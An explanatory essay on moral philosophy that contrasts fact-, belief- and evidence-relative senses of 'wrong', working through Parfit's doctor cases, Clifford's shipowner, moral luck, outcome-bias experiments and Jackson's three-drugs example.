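# Evidence-relative duties: why a decision may need good grounds as well as a correct result

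## True beliefs, justified beliefs and three senses of "wrong"

In moral philosophy, a person's evidence-relative duty is what that person ought to do given what the evidence supports, even if the evidence is misleading. Philosophers contrast it with fact-relative duty, which depends on all the relevant facts, known or not, and with belief-relative duty, which depends on what the person believes, however badly supported. The three duties are the same for someone who knows everything relevant, but they can differ when a person is ignorant of some facts or mistaken about them, which is the usual situation for doctors, judges and drivers overtaking on country roads.

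Philosophers disagree about which of the three senses determines a person's moral duty. Objectivists hold that the facts alone fix duty, so a decision that was in fact the best one open to the agent cannot have been wrong, however carelessly the agent reached it. Others hold that duty depends on the evidence, so a decision made on bad grounds can be wrong even when it turns out well. The dispute involves epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, because judging someone's grounds means judging how they formed their beliefs.

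### Belief, truth, evidence and justification

*The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) describes a match in which the home team is so far behind near the end that most of the crowd believes it will lose, but it recovers in the final seconds and wins. The crowd's evidence was what it had to go on, namely the score, the minutes left and the way such matches usually end. Its belief was false, but it was justified because the evidence strongly supported it and nobody in the stands had better evidence. If one supporter had been certain of victory all along because she had put on her lucky scarf, her belief would have been true but unjustified, since nothing supported it.

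Truth depends on how things are, whether or not anyone can find out. A tossed coin lands heads or tails even if nobody ever checks it. Justification depends on the support a belief has. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, a true belief without that support might as well be a lucky guess.

"Belief" here means having settled a question, which is more than thinking something likely. Someone who considered the home team the favourite before the match, but thought it could well lose, did not yet believe in this sense that it would win. A belief can be justified even if nobody has defended it. Most people would not know how to argue that five and five make ten, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but they are still justified in believing it.

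Philosophers disagree about what the support must consist of. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that a belief is justified when it is the attitude that best fits the believer's evidence, while reliabilists hold that it is justified when the process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs. Both accounts lead to the same conclusions about the crowd and the scarf.

Even a justified true belief may not be knowledge. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, imagined people looking for water on a hot day who see a mirage, walk to the spot and find water there under a rock. They had some reason to believe there was water there, but they were right by luck.

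### Parfit's three senses of "wrong"

Derek Parfit (1942–2017), a British moral philosopher, applied these distinctions to action in the seventh chapter of *On What Matters* (2011). He starts from "wrong" in what he calls the ordinary sense, the one people use about agents who know all the morally relevant facts. He then defines three further senses for agents who may not know them. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine quotes the definitions, which come to this:

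- An act is wrong in the **fact-relative** sense just when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts.
- An act is wrong in the **belief-relative** sense just when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true.
- An act is wrong in the **evidence-relative** sense just when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and if those beliefs were true.

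To apply the last definition, one first replaces the agent's actual beliefs with those the evidence supports, and then supposes that those beliefs are true.

Suppose that a doctor gives a patient a treatment that, on the available evidence, is almost certain to kill. The doctor believes, without good reason, that it will save the patient's life, and it does. The doctor did nothing wrong in the fact-relative sense, because someone who knew all the facts, including that this patient would survive, would have given the treatment. Nor was the act wrong in the belief-relative sense, because the doctor believed the treatment would save the patient's life, and doctors should give life-saving treatments. But it was wrong in the evidence-relative sense, because a doctor who believed what the evidence supported would have expected the treatment to kill. If the patient had died, the act would also have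 been wrong in the fact-relative sense, but the other two verdicts would not change.

Parfit works through six such cases. *Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011), a commentary on the chapter, sets out each one. In the table, "right" means only "not wrong".

| On the evidence, the treatment would almost certainly | The doctor believed it would | In fact it | Fact-relative | Evidence-relative | Belief-relative |
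|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kill | save | killed | wrong | wrong | right |
| save | kill | saved | right | right | wrong |
| kill | save | saved | right | wrong | right |
| save | kill | killed | wrong | right | wrong |
| save | save | killed | wrong | right | right |
| kill | kill | saved | right | wrong | wrong |

These are all the ways three yes-or-no verdicts can disagree, and each pair of rows shows a problem with using only one sense of "wrong". If the word had only its belief-relative sense, the doctor in the first row, whose groundless optimism killed a patient, would have done nothing wrong. If it had only its evidence-relative sense, the doctor in the fourth row would have acted rightly despite deliberately killing the patient. If it had only its fact-relative sense, the doctor in the fifth row, who gave a well-supported treatment and had terrible luck, would have acted wrongly,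 while the failed poisoner in the sixth would not have.

The definitions work well when the evidence supports one definite belief, but they have a technical weakness when it leaves several possibilities open. A physician might have a safe partial cure and two other drugs, one a full cure and one a poison, that she cannot tell apart. Her beliefs may all be true already, so supposing them true changes nothing, and the definitions count the safe drug as wrong because one of the others would do better. Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, raises this difficulty with Parfit's own example of trapped miners, in which Parfit favours the cautious choice. The evidence-relative sense survives the objection, but it needs a definition that allows for probabilities.

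### Good grounds and good results

Much of the drama in Parfit's cases comes from doctors who want to kill. If we set those doctors aside, we can still ask whether the evidence supported a decision and whether the decision turned out well. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, as the example of a driver overtaking a slow lorry can show.

| | It turned out well | It turned out badly |
|---|---|---|
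| **The evidence supported the decision** | The driver sees a long, empty stretch of road, overtakes and gets past safely. | The driver sees a long, empty stretch of road and overtakes. A sound-looking tyre with a hidden flaw bursts, and a passenger is hurt. |
| **The evidence did not support the decision** | **The driver overtakes on a blind bend, sure that nothing is coming. Nothing is.** | The driver overtakes on a blind bend, sure that nothing is coming. A van is. |

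The case in bold is the difficult one. The road was clear and nobody was hurt, so anyone who still thinks that the driver did wrong has to find the fault in the grounds for the decision. Parfit's doctor, who saves a patient with an apparently lethal treatment, belongs in the same cell. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who talks himself into trusting an unsound ship. That shipowner belongs there too, provided that the ship comes home.

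The top right-hand cell contains the reverse problem. Someone who judges by results alone must say that the careful driver chose wrongly, and will then want to add that it was not the driver's fault. That is a second kind of judgement, about blame, and it is easy to confuse with the first.

### Wrongness, blame, irrationality and bad results

A bad result does not by itself show that anyone behaved badly. A patient can die under the best treatment anyone could have given, which is terrible, but no one has acted wrongly in any of Parfit's senses. A good result likewise shows nothing about the person who brought it about. In an example from The Philosophers' Magazine, someone takes candy from a baby and throws it in the dirt for fun, unaware that it is laced with poison. This saves the child's life but does not make the person any less selfish.

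A person can also act wrongly without being blameworthy. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Peter Graham describes someone who leaves a cloakroom with another person's jacket, which looks identical to their own, and has no way of knowing about the mistake. For an objectivist, this violates the owner's rights and is wrong. Yet indignation would be out of place, and on the account of blame Graham uses, a person is blameworthy only if guilt, resentment or indignation would be fitting. He credits G. E. Moore with the most famous use of the distinction between wrongness and blameworthiness to defend objectivism, in 1912.

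In another of Graham's examples, a woman can help a friend look for a lost wallet by switching on the light, and nothing suggests to her that someone has wired the switch to a bomb. An objectivist can say that flipping the switch would be wrong and even that she would be to blame for not flipping it, since as far as she can tell she would be refusing an easy, harmless favour.

Parfit ties blame to the belief-relative sense, so it depends on whether the act would have been wrong if the agent's beliefs about the facts had been true. Luck makes no difference, and a poisoner whose victim happens to recover is as blameworthy as one whose victim dies. Parfit calls this the Kantian view and rejects a "semi-Kantian" compromise on which success adds to the blame. He also recognises a fourth, moral-belief-relative sense, in which an act is wrong just when the agent believes it to be wrong. Doing what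 one believes to be wrong may deserve blame, but there is no corresponding sense of "right", because believing an act to be right does not make it right.

According to a reader's notes on the chapter, *Parfit, Derek* (2012), Parfit does not treat failing to believe what the evidence supports as morally culpable in itself. On this account, the lucky doctor who misjudged the evidence did something wrong in the evidence-relative sense but is not to blame for it, a conclusion many people will resist.

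In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Christian Tarsney, Teruji Thomas and William MacAskill observe that we would blame a doctor who gambled with a possibly fatal drug even if the gamble succeeded. But their doctor knows she is gambling, so Parfit can agree with them. The hard case for him is a doctor who sincerely believes the treatment is safe, but only because she has not bothered to read the literature.

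Irrationality is different again. Parfit imagines a person who faces a poisonous snake and believes that only running away will save them, when in fact only standing still will. Given that belief, standing still would be irrational, even though it is what the person has most reason to do. Chappell (2021) makes the general point in *Parfit's Ethics* that an agent can act rationally on mistaken beliefs and thereby fail to do what they ought to do, given the facts.

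A charge of irrationality can also apply either to a belief or to the step from belief to action. The driver on the blind bend was not justified in being sure that the road was clear, but, once sure of it, made no further mistake in pulling out.

### Which sense matters in deciding

Parfit writes that "we ought to use 'wrong' in all these senses", because people who use only some of them will miss important truths and disagree needlessly. He uses the belief-relative sense for questions of blame. When people must decide without knowing the relevant facts, they have to go by belief and evidence, and Parfit says, in a line that Kiesewetter quotes, that "we can ignore the fact-relative sense".

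In remarks like this, Parfit sets aside the fact-relative sense of "wrong" for one purpose, but he can still need it for another. According to the notes in *Parfit, Derek*, he regards the fact-relative senses as the most fundamental and relies on them in the search for true moral principles. *Parfit on Moral Concepts* therefore goes too far in taking such remarks to mean that he in effect gives up fact-relative wrongness altogether.

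The Philosophers' Magazine is sympathetic to, but ultimately rejects, a proposal to avoid multiplying senses of "wrong" by keeping a single sense and varying what one takes as given: wrong given all the facts, wrong given only the evidence, and so on. It argues that there is no answer to what someone ought to do "given only that she promised", because whether a promise binds depends on further facts, such as whether anyone forced her to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats the wording as less important for ethics than whether there really are separate standards relative to facts, beliefs and evidence, and how much each of them matters.

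Andrew Sepielli distinguishes "dividers", who accept several legitimate senses of "ought", from "debaters", who think there is only one and argue about what determines it. Parfit is a divider, while Graham is a debater. Graham's argument starts from a conscientious person who is trying to decide what to do and asks, "What would be morally wrong for me to do in this situation?" He says this person is asking one question. Objectivists and their opponents disagree about the answer, and distinguishing senses of "wrong" does not resolve their disagreement.

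Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) that both kinds of "ought" have a legitimate use. We use the objective one to pick out the best option and the subjective one to pick out the wisest option on the evidence. A conscientious person ultimately cares about how good the options really are, and decides what to do by asking which is wisest. Chappell doubts that either side would deny this, so he doubts there is much left to argue about.

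Kiesewetter thinks that something does remain, at least for Parfit. In Parfit's theory, only facts give people reasons to act. The evidence-relative "ought" refers only to what a person would have reason to do if certain beliefs were true. There are endless truths like this that nobody needs to consider, such as what one would have reason to do if some stranger's beliefs were true. Yet Parfit tells people to decide by their own beliefs and evidence. He therefore needs to explain why these hypothetical truths should matter to a decision when those about the stranger's beliefs don't, and Kiesewetter cannot see how to do so without admitting that they involve actual reasons.

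## Why a decision can be wrong although it turned out well

The best-known argument that a lucky decision can still be wrong is in Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that it is old, not very well built and often in need of repair. He begins to doubt that it is seaworthy and thinks that perhaps he ought to have it overhauled, though this would be very expensive. The doubts make him unhappy, so he works to get rid of them. He tells himself that the ship has survived many storms, that Providence will surely protect the families on board, and that it is ungenerous to suspect builders and contractors. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

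Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner's sincerity does not excuse him, since "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound after all and made this voyage and many others safely. In his view, this would lessen the owner's guilt "not one jot", and the only difference would be that nobody found him out.

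Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. When the ship sinks, the owner is guilty.
2. He is guilty because of how he came by his belief that she was safe. He had no right to it on his evidence, and holding it sincerely is no excuse.
3. When the ship arrives, he came by the belief in the same way. He had the same evidence, stifled the same doubts and gave the same order to sail.
4. An action is right or wrong once and for all when someone does it, and its later results cannot change that.
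5. So the owner is equally guilty whether the ship sinks or arrives.

The fourth premise supports the conclusion less than it seems to. The two versions differ not only in their results but also in the state of the ship's hull when she left port. An objectivist can therefore agree that actions are right or wrong for ever and add that sending a sound ship was right for ever. Only the second premise rules out this reply, because it bases the owner's guilt on how he came to his belief, which makes the state of the hull irrelevant. Nobody dies in the second version, so the owner cannot be guilty of any deaths there. If he is equally guilty in both versions, as the argument concludes, he must be guilty of something he did in both, such as sending people to sea on grounds like these.

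In Clifford's second example, some agitators accuse members of a religious minority of stealing children to convert them, and try to ruin the careers of the people they name. A commission finds that the accused are innocent and that the agitators could easily have discovered this. Clifford then supposes that a better inquiry proves the accused guilty. The agitators will say that they were right all along. Clifford agrees that their accusations were true, but replies that they had no right to believe them and still did wrong.

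### Three faults in one story

The blog post *Clifford's Sea Captain* (2017) argues that the shipowner is a poor test case because he has too many faults. The mention of insurance money hints at greed. Even without the greed, he has too little evidence, deceives himself, and fails to have the ship inspected. It helps to vary the story so that he has only one of these faults at a time, and to suppose in each case that the ship arrives.

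In the first case, a shipowner has too little evidence. He is in a remote port where nobody can examine a hull, and he has no doubts to stifle and nothing to gain by hurrying. Ten safe crossings don't prove that his old ship is fit for an eleventh, but he honestly thinks they do, and he sends it out with families on board. This still looks wrong, because he could have kept the ship in port and he had no right, on his evidence, to dismiss the risk to the passengers. Many people will blame him less than Clifford's owner, since he reasoned badly but in good faith.

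Self-deception alone may not make a decision wrong. Suppose a surveyor has just examined the ship thoroughly and the owner has read the favourable report. The owner is anxious and takes no comfort from reports, so he calms himself by thinking about Providence, as he would have done if the report had been bad. Sending the ship does not seem wrong here, since there was every reason to trust it, unless one thinks that he must also have acted because of the report. Even so, his disregard for reports makes him unfit to be put in charge of another ship.

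In the remaining variant, the owner only fails to inspect the ship. A surveyor passed it last month, nothing has happened to it since, and the owner does not order another survey. He has done nothing wrong unless a rule requires one. If the law demands an inspection before every emigrant voyage, he has done wrong by skipping it, even if the hull is sound. So failing to inspect seems to be a fault either because the owner had too little evidence without an inspection or because he owed the passengers one anyway.

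Suppose another owner keeps his doubts and sends the ship anyway, thinking it may well sink. He has deceived nobody, including himself, and has no unsupported belief that the ship is safe, yet he seems at least as bad as Clifford's owner.

That variant supports the main objection in *Clifford's Sea Captain*, that the owner's belief is irrelevant. Once he had serious doubts about the ship, he had a duty to check it, even if he was over-anxious and a calmer look at the evidence would have settled those doubts. On this view the ship's soundness is no defence, because his duty did not depend on his later belief, whether or not it was true.

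Clifford anticipated a version of this objection. A shipowner could say that he was perfectly certain of his ship but would have her examined all the same. Clifford accepts that even a man with a fixed belief can choose how to act on it. But he thinks we must condemn the belief as well, because someone who is already convinced cannot investigate as fairly as someone in doubt. That may be true of an owner who inspects the hull himself, but it is much less convincing for one who can hire a surveyor. The objection therefore seriously weakens Clifford's claim that the belief itself was wrong, but it does not excuse the lucky owner. If he had a duty to inspect whatever he believed, he broke it in both versions of the story.

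Zamulinski (2013) argues in *The Cliffordian Virtue* that people should try to avoid all unsupported beliefs, even harmless ones. False beliefs sometimes lead people to fail in their obligations, so people should try to avoid false beliefs of that kind. They cannot do this by allowing themselves only the harmless unsupported beliefs. They would have to recognize that a belief was unsupported, work out that it would do no harm, and then choose to believe it, but nobody can choose beliefs in this way. Zamulinski compares defending unsupported beliefs by pointing to the ones that turn out true to defending gambling by counting only the wins.

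This is a good argument for a policy, but it does not quite show that every breach of the policy is wrong, since a sensible rule can have harmless exceptions. Zamulinski himself judges people by whether they tried to avoid unsupported beliefs. The lucky shipowner fails this standard because he tried to acquire one.

### A driver who knows the odds

Mason's *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (2013) opens with a case without self-deception. A driver approaches a familiar junction in the middle of the night. Other cars are rare there, and she would probably see one if it came, but there is a small chance that she would not. At her speed, a crash would probably kill someone. If she gets home sooner, she can send an email before the London stock exchange opens and perhaps save many people a lot of money. May she speed through without stopping? Does it matter if, unknown to her, the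 road is empty?

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of another car is one in a hundred and that she would fail to see it one time in ten. Speeding through then carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash. Stopping would take perhaps ten seconds, and there is only a small chance that those ten seconds decide whether the email arrives in time. On these figures she should stop, because speeding through means accepting a real risk of killing someone for a slightly better chance of saving other people money.

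If her passenger were bleeding to death, the same risk might be worth taking, and it would still have been worth taking if a car had appeared.

Clifford's diagnosis does not fit this driver. Her belief that the road is probably clear is true and well supported, and she has not suppressed any doubts. If she does wrong, it is in how she acts on that belief. Her evidence justifies believing that the road is probably clear, but not crossing it at speed when a mistake could kill someone. A decision can therefore have inadequate grounds even when every belief behind it is true and well supported.

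Mason says no more about the junction case, but her later argument supplies an answer. She separates goodness, which belongs to states of affairs, from rightness, which concerns what a particular agent ought to do and can depend on the agent's position, including what they know. If only the very best result mattered morally, morality would be like tennis. A tennis player might have to choose among three strategies. The first will win many points but lose the match. One of the other two will win the match and the other will lose it badly, but the player doesn't know which is which. The player should still gamble on one of those two, because points are worth nothing if the match is lost.

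But in most of life lesser goods count for something and disasters count against us. A company that wants as much profit as possible would program its investment software to balance likely gains against likely losses, not to chase the biggest possible gain at any risk. Mason concludes that where rightness depends on how much good an act does, risk is part of what makes the act right or wrong. Speeding through the empty junction may have turned out to be the best thing the driver could have done without being the right thing to do.

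Mason accepts that the argument is limited because it requires a scale for weighing outcomes, which someone who believes in absolute rules may not have. If the only relevant rule is "kill no one", the driver who crosses an empty junction has obeyed that rule.

### Can luck make a wrong act right?

Clifford and Mason both assume that results beyond the agent's control cannot change how a decision should be judged. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel challenged this assumption in a pair of 1976 papers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) says that moral luck occurs when we can correctly judge someone morally even though much of what we judge them for depends on factors beyond their control.

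Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, describes a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the death, but if no child appears he will blame himself only slightly, although he was just as negligent. In another of Nagel's examples, someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it has not. Nagel suggests that culpability in such cases corresponds to the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. He cannot mean this quite literally, because a harmless outcome would then reduce the blame to zero, and he still calls the person careless when the baby survives.

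These examples are about how much blame people deserve. They cast doubt on Clifford's claim that the owner is *equally* guilty in both versions, but none of them shows that neglect is permissible when it causes no harm. The claim of equal guilt can also be defended. Michael Zimmerman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, distinguishes how many things a person is responsible for from how blameworthy that person is. On his view, an owner whose ship sinks is responsible for the deaths as well as for his reckless decision, but he is no more blameworthy than if the ship had arrived safely.

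In Nagel's political examples, luck seems to decide even whether an act was justified. Someone who starts a violent revolution against an authoritarian regime will be responsible for much pointless suffering if it fails, but "will be justified by the outcome" if it succeeds. Nagel does not think the verdict changes over time. One can say beforehand that the revolution will be justified if it succeeds and not otherwise, so he can agree with Clifford that an act is right or wrong for ever, while holding that the verdict can depend on results.

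But Nagel adds that some things are "so risky, that no results can make them all right". Sending families to sea in a doubtful ship to save the cost of repairs is surely a good candidate. He also says that if the American Revolution had ended in bloody failure, its leaders would still have made "a noble attempt", though they would have had to blame themselves for what followed. He seems to be assessing the attempt separately from its outcome.

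The encyclopedia reports David Enoch's argument that we can assess a decision separately from its result. In his example, a basketball coach must decide who takes the last shot in a tied game. We can ask how well she chose, given the probabilities, and a miss does not turn a good choice into a bad one. If we can assess a choice's rationality this way, we need a reason to think we cannot assess its morality the same way. Nagel might reply that our actual judgements still depend on results, however persuasive such reasoning is. He also finds the case against moral luck compelling, and thinks the problem may have no solution.

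Williams raises a different challenge with a simplified version of the painter Gauguin's life, in which Gauguin abandons his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will succeed. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, explains that for Williams, Gauguin has a basis for thinking that what he did was justified only if he succeeds. He is unjustified if he fails because his talent is too small, but he merely lacks a justification if a shipwreck stops him before he can test it.

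Williams does not hold that success cancels the wrong. Gauguin's family can still complain, because his paintings do not justify his choice to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams later allowed that morality, in the narrow sense he was attacking, does exclude luck, but argued that it is not the most important standard for a life. Clifford could accept that morality excludes luck and keep his premise. Appealing to a standard other than morality would do little for the shipowner, since the ship's arrival shows nothing to his credit, whereas a painter's success at least shows that he had talent.

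### A bad man and a right act

Another objection to Clifford is that he confuses judging the owner with judging what the owner did. Sending a sound ship to sea harmed nobody, and the passengers got the voyage they had paid for. On this view, we should think worse of the owner because he was careless with other people's lives, but his act was all right. We say something similar about a person who, for fun, takes away a child's sweets that happen to be poisoned.

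Clifford's argument is partly open to this reply. One of his reasons for condemning unsupported beliefs that happen to be true is that they make the believer credulous, just as a harmless theft makes the thief dishonest. This reason concerns character, and it also depends on consequences, since a single lapse might not create a habit.

The reply works less well for Mason's driver. She may be a kind and careful person who wants to help others and for once misjudges what helping is worth. It would be unfair to call her a bad person because of one decision at a junction, but we can still criticise that decision. A friend in the passenger seat who said "don't" would have given good advice, even though the road turned out to be empty. The emigrants also have a complaint against the owner, whatever his character, because he gambled with their lives without telling them.

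An objectivist can grant that the choice was faulty and still deny that it was wrong, but can then no longer say that the only fault was in the person's character. The remaining disagreement is over which assessment determines a person's duty.

### How people judge decisions when they know the result

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, the psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments on how far results affect people's judgements of decisions. A result can be legitimate evidence about a decision. If we do not know what a surgeon knew, a patient's death is some sign that the risk was high. Baron and Hershey therefore told their subjects everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities, and then varied the result.

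In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that stops him working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. On a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

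| Experiment | Subjects | What they judged | Average advantage of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Choices between money gambles, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions by physicians who do not operate themselves, from −30 to 30 | 2.9 |
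| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose gambles for them | More willing after wins than after losses |

In one condition of the last experiment, the unlucky student had reasoned better than the lucky one. An imagined student draws a card from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black, then switches to an ordinary deck for a second draw. Red wins. Switching makes sense after a black card but is a poor move after a red one, which is a sign that the unknown deck has many reds. Yet of the 29 subjects told that the student won both times, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 told that the student lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

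In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-operation case with preregistered hypotheses and 692 people recruited online. In the first 1988 experiment, each student had rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. In the replication, each person rated only one. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77. The 1988 differences for the same cases work out at 0.53 and 0.21, but the change of design makes them hard to compare with the new ones. The replication used only one scenario, and everyone was told the result, so it doesn't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

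Both studies found the bias even among people who rejected it in principle. In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether results should count. Seven said no but still showed the bias. In the replication, the 44 people who said results should not count still rated the successful decision 0.64 standard deviations higher.

Knowing the result changes how people rate a decision, even when they know what the decision-maker knew. In the replication, the result mostly changed how strongly they approved, since the average rating stayed on the "correct" side even when the patient died.

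These findings cannot settle whether results *should* count. Calling the influence of results a "bias" assumes that they should not. Baron and Hershey start from the principle that information available only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality, which their experiments do not test. Someone who believes in moral luck could describe the same ratings as a proper response to something that matters. Counting opinions would not settle the question either. Most participants in the replication thought that results should count, with averages above 4 on a five-point scale, whereas most of the few students asked in 1988 thought the opposite. The subjects were also rating the quality of defensible medical decisions, not judging whether a reckless one was morally wrong.

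Psychological findings can weaken an argument that relies on our reactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery in which people who compared a harmful and a harmless case side by side tended to find both agents equally blameworthy. People who saw only one case blamed the agent more when there was harm, almost entirely because they thought that agent had been more negligent. If we blame Nagel's unlucky driver more for the same reason, we are mistaken about the case, because Nagel stipulates that both drivers were equally negligent.

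## Does duty follow the facts or the evidence?

Knowing how a decision turned out distorts people's judgement of it. Moral philosophers have a case that avoids this problem because it can be judged without knowing the result. A physician chooses among three drugs, knowing before she acts that the one she picks is not the best. Most people think she chooses rightly. If they are correct, duty does not simply follow the facts.

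### From Moore to the three drugs

In 1912 G. E. Moore held that people ought to do whatever would actually have the best consequences. W. D. Ross disagreed with Moore about much else, but in *The Right and the Good* (1930) he too implicitly tied duty to the facts. He changed his mind after reading H. A. Prichard's "Duty and Ignorance of Fact" (1932), and in *Foundations of Ethics* (1939) he argued that people ought to do what they believe to be best. Michael Zimmerman finds Ross's arguments weak in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008).

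One of those arguments is about luck. Ross thought that an act cannot be a duty unless it is reasonable, and that doing what is in fact best can be unreasonable. Zimmerman imagines a doctor who throws a cloth over three drugs, reaches underneath and gives the patient one at random. Even if she happens to pick the best drug, she has acted unreasonably. An objectivist can answer that the fact that the drug would work was still a reason to give it. Even if Ross's argument refuted objectivism, it would not show that belief is enough for duty.

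Ross also suggested that people are to blame exactly when they fail in their duty, and exactly when they fail to do what they believe best. It would follow that the two failures are the same. This rules out blameless wrongdoing, such as taking someone else's jacket because it looks identical to yours.

Belief-relative duty also has odd consequences, and Mason lists several that Zimmerman has pointed out. On this view, people could always discover their duties by introspection, someone with no beliefs about what was best would have no duties, and Hitler would have acted rightly if he was sincere. Most of the later debate has therefore been about whether duty depends on the facts or the evidence.

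The example that now dominates that argument comes from Donald Regan (1980), and its best-known version is Frank Jackson's (1991). Clayton Littlejohn, in a critical notice also called *Living with Uncertainty*, reports that Regan's examples changed the mind of Zimmerman, who had previously leaned towards Moore's side.

In Jackson's example, a physician called Jill has a patient, John, with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him. B is the cure, but Jill has no way of telling which is which.

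Suppose a full cure is worth 100, a partial cure 80, no treatment 0 and death −1,000, and that B and C are equally likely, on Jill's evidence, to be the cure. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. For drug B this is half of 100 plus half of −1,000, or −450.

| Option | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
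|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Drug B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| Drug C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zimmerman labels the drugs differently, with drug B as the safe one and drug A as the full cure. He also uses milder values, which Holly Smith (2011) sets out in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*: 50 for a full cure, 40 for a partial one and −100 for death. The exact figures hardly matter, since the safe drug still has a much higher expected value, 40 compared with −25. With the labels and values in the table, Jill would have to be more than 98% sure that drug B was the cure before giving it had the higher expected value.

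Jill's case is special because she knows that drug A is not in fact the best option. The cure, whether it is B or C, is worth 100, while A is worth only 80. A different doctor might have misleading evidence that one drug is a complete cure, and give it to a patient who then dies. As Littlejohn says, an objectivist can call this an excusable mistake, because the doctor was trying to do what was best. But if Jill gives drug A, she is not trying to do what is best.

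An objectivist also can't explain her choice by saying that she should do whatever is most likely to be right, because drug A has no chance of being the best option, while B and C each have an even chance. Zimmerman first states his own view roughly, as the claim that people ought to do what is probably best, and this fails for the same reason. His considered view is that they ought to choose the option with the greatest "expectable" value, which is expected value adjusted to allow for uncertainty about how good the outcomes would be as well as about which will occur.

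### Zimmerman's argument

Not everyone agrees that Jill should play safe. Fred Feldman, as Mason reports, discussed an example with the same structure in 1986 and insisted that the right thing to do is to prescribe the drug that would actually be best. He was not contradicting himself, and Mason concludes that the example alone is no argument against him. Zimmerman turned it into one:

1. The "ought" in dispute is the one that a morally conscientious person has in mind when she asks what she ought to do.
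2. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong in that sense.
3. If Jill is conscientious, she will give John drug A.
4. Jill knows that drug A is not the best option in fact.
5. If objectivism is true, it is wrong to choose anything but the best option.
6. So if objectivism is true, and a conscientious Jill knows that it is, she will deliberately do what she believes to be wrong. Premise 2 rules this out, so objectivism is false.

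The first premise is meant to keep the two sides talking about the same thing. The third has wide support. Littlejohn remarks that Zimmerman expects even the ghost of G. E. Moore to recommend the safe drug. The last step assumes that Jill accepts objectivism, since she could give drug A with a clear conscience if she had never heard of it. This gap is small, because it would be very strange if learning the truth about morality made a conscientious doctor start gambling with her patient's life.

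The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second premise, which sounds right because it would be odd for Jill to give John the safe drug while telling him that she was wronging him. But the premise forbids only *deliberate* wrongdoing, and Zimmerman accepts that conscientious people sometimes risk doing wrong. Smith uses this concession against the premise. Suppose Jill's evidence makes it 99.98% likely that objectivism is true. She must then think it 99.98% likely that giving drug A is wrong. She should still give it, because the other drugs are so much more dangerous. The same holds at 99.998% and at still higher probabilities. If a conscientious person can do what is almost certainly wrong to keep John safe, it is hard to see why she can't do it once she simply believes that it is wrong.

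### Small wrongs and grave ones

Graham accepts objectivism but thinks that Jill should give drug A, so he rejects the second premise. In *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness*, he argues that a conscientious person's concern to avoid wrongdoing varies with how wrong each option would be. Leaving John with part of a skin complaint that Jill could have cured is a slight wrong, and killing him is a very grave one. Jill accepts the certainty of the slight wrong to avoid an even chance of the grave one.

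This explains Jill's choice well, but it is hard to say how it differs from prospectivism. In *The Zimmerman-Graham Debate on Objectivism versus Prospectivism* (2018), Smith argues that if Graham's theory gives different advice from Zimmerman's, the advice is implausible, and if it gives the same advice, it is no serious challenge to Zimmerman.

The figures for the three drugs show how both halves work. Suppose the gravity of a wrong is the amount by which an act falls short of the best option. Drug A always falls short by 20. Drug B falls short by nothing if it is the cure and by 1,100 if it is the poison, which averages 550. So drug A carries the least expected wrongness. The best option is worth 100 whichever drug is the cure, so an option's average shortfall is 100 minus its expected value. The option with the least expected wrongness here is therefore also the one with the highest expected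 value.

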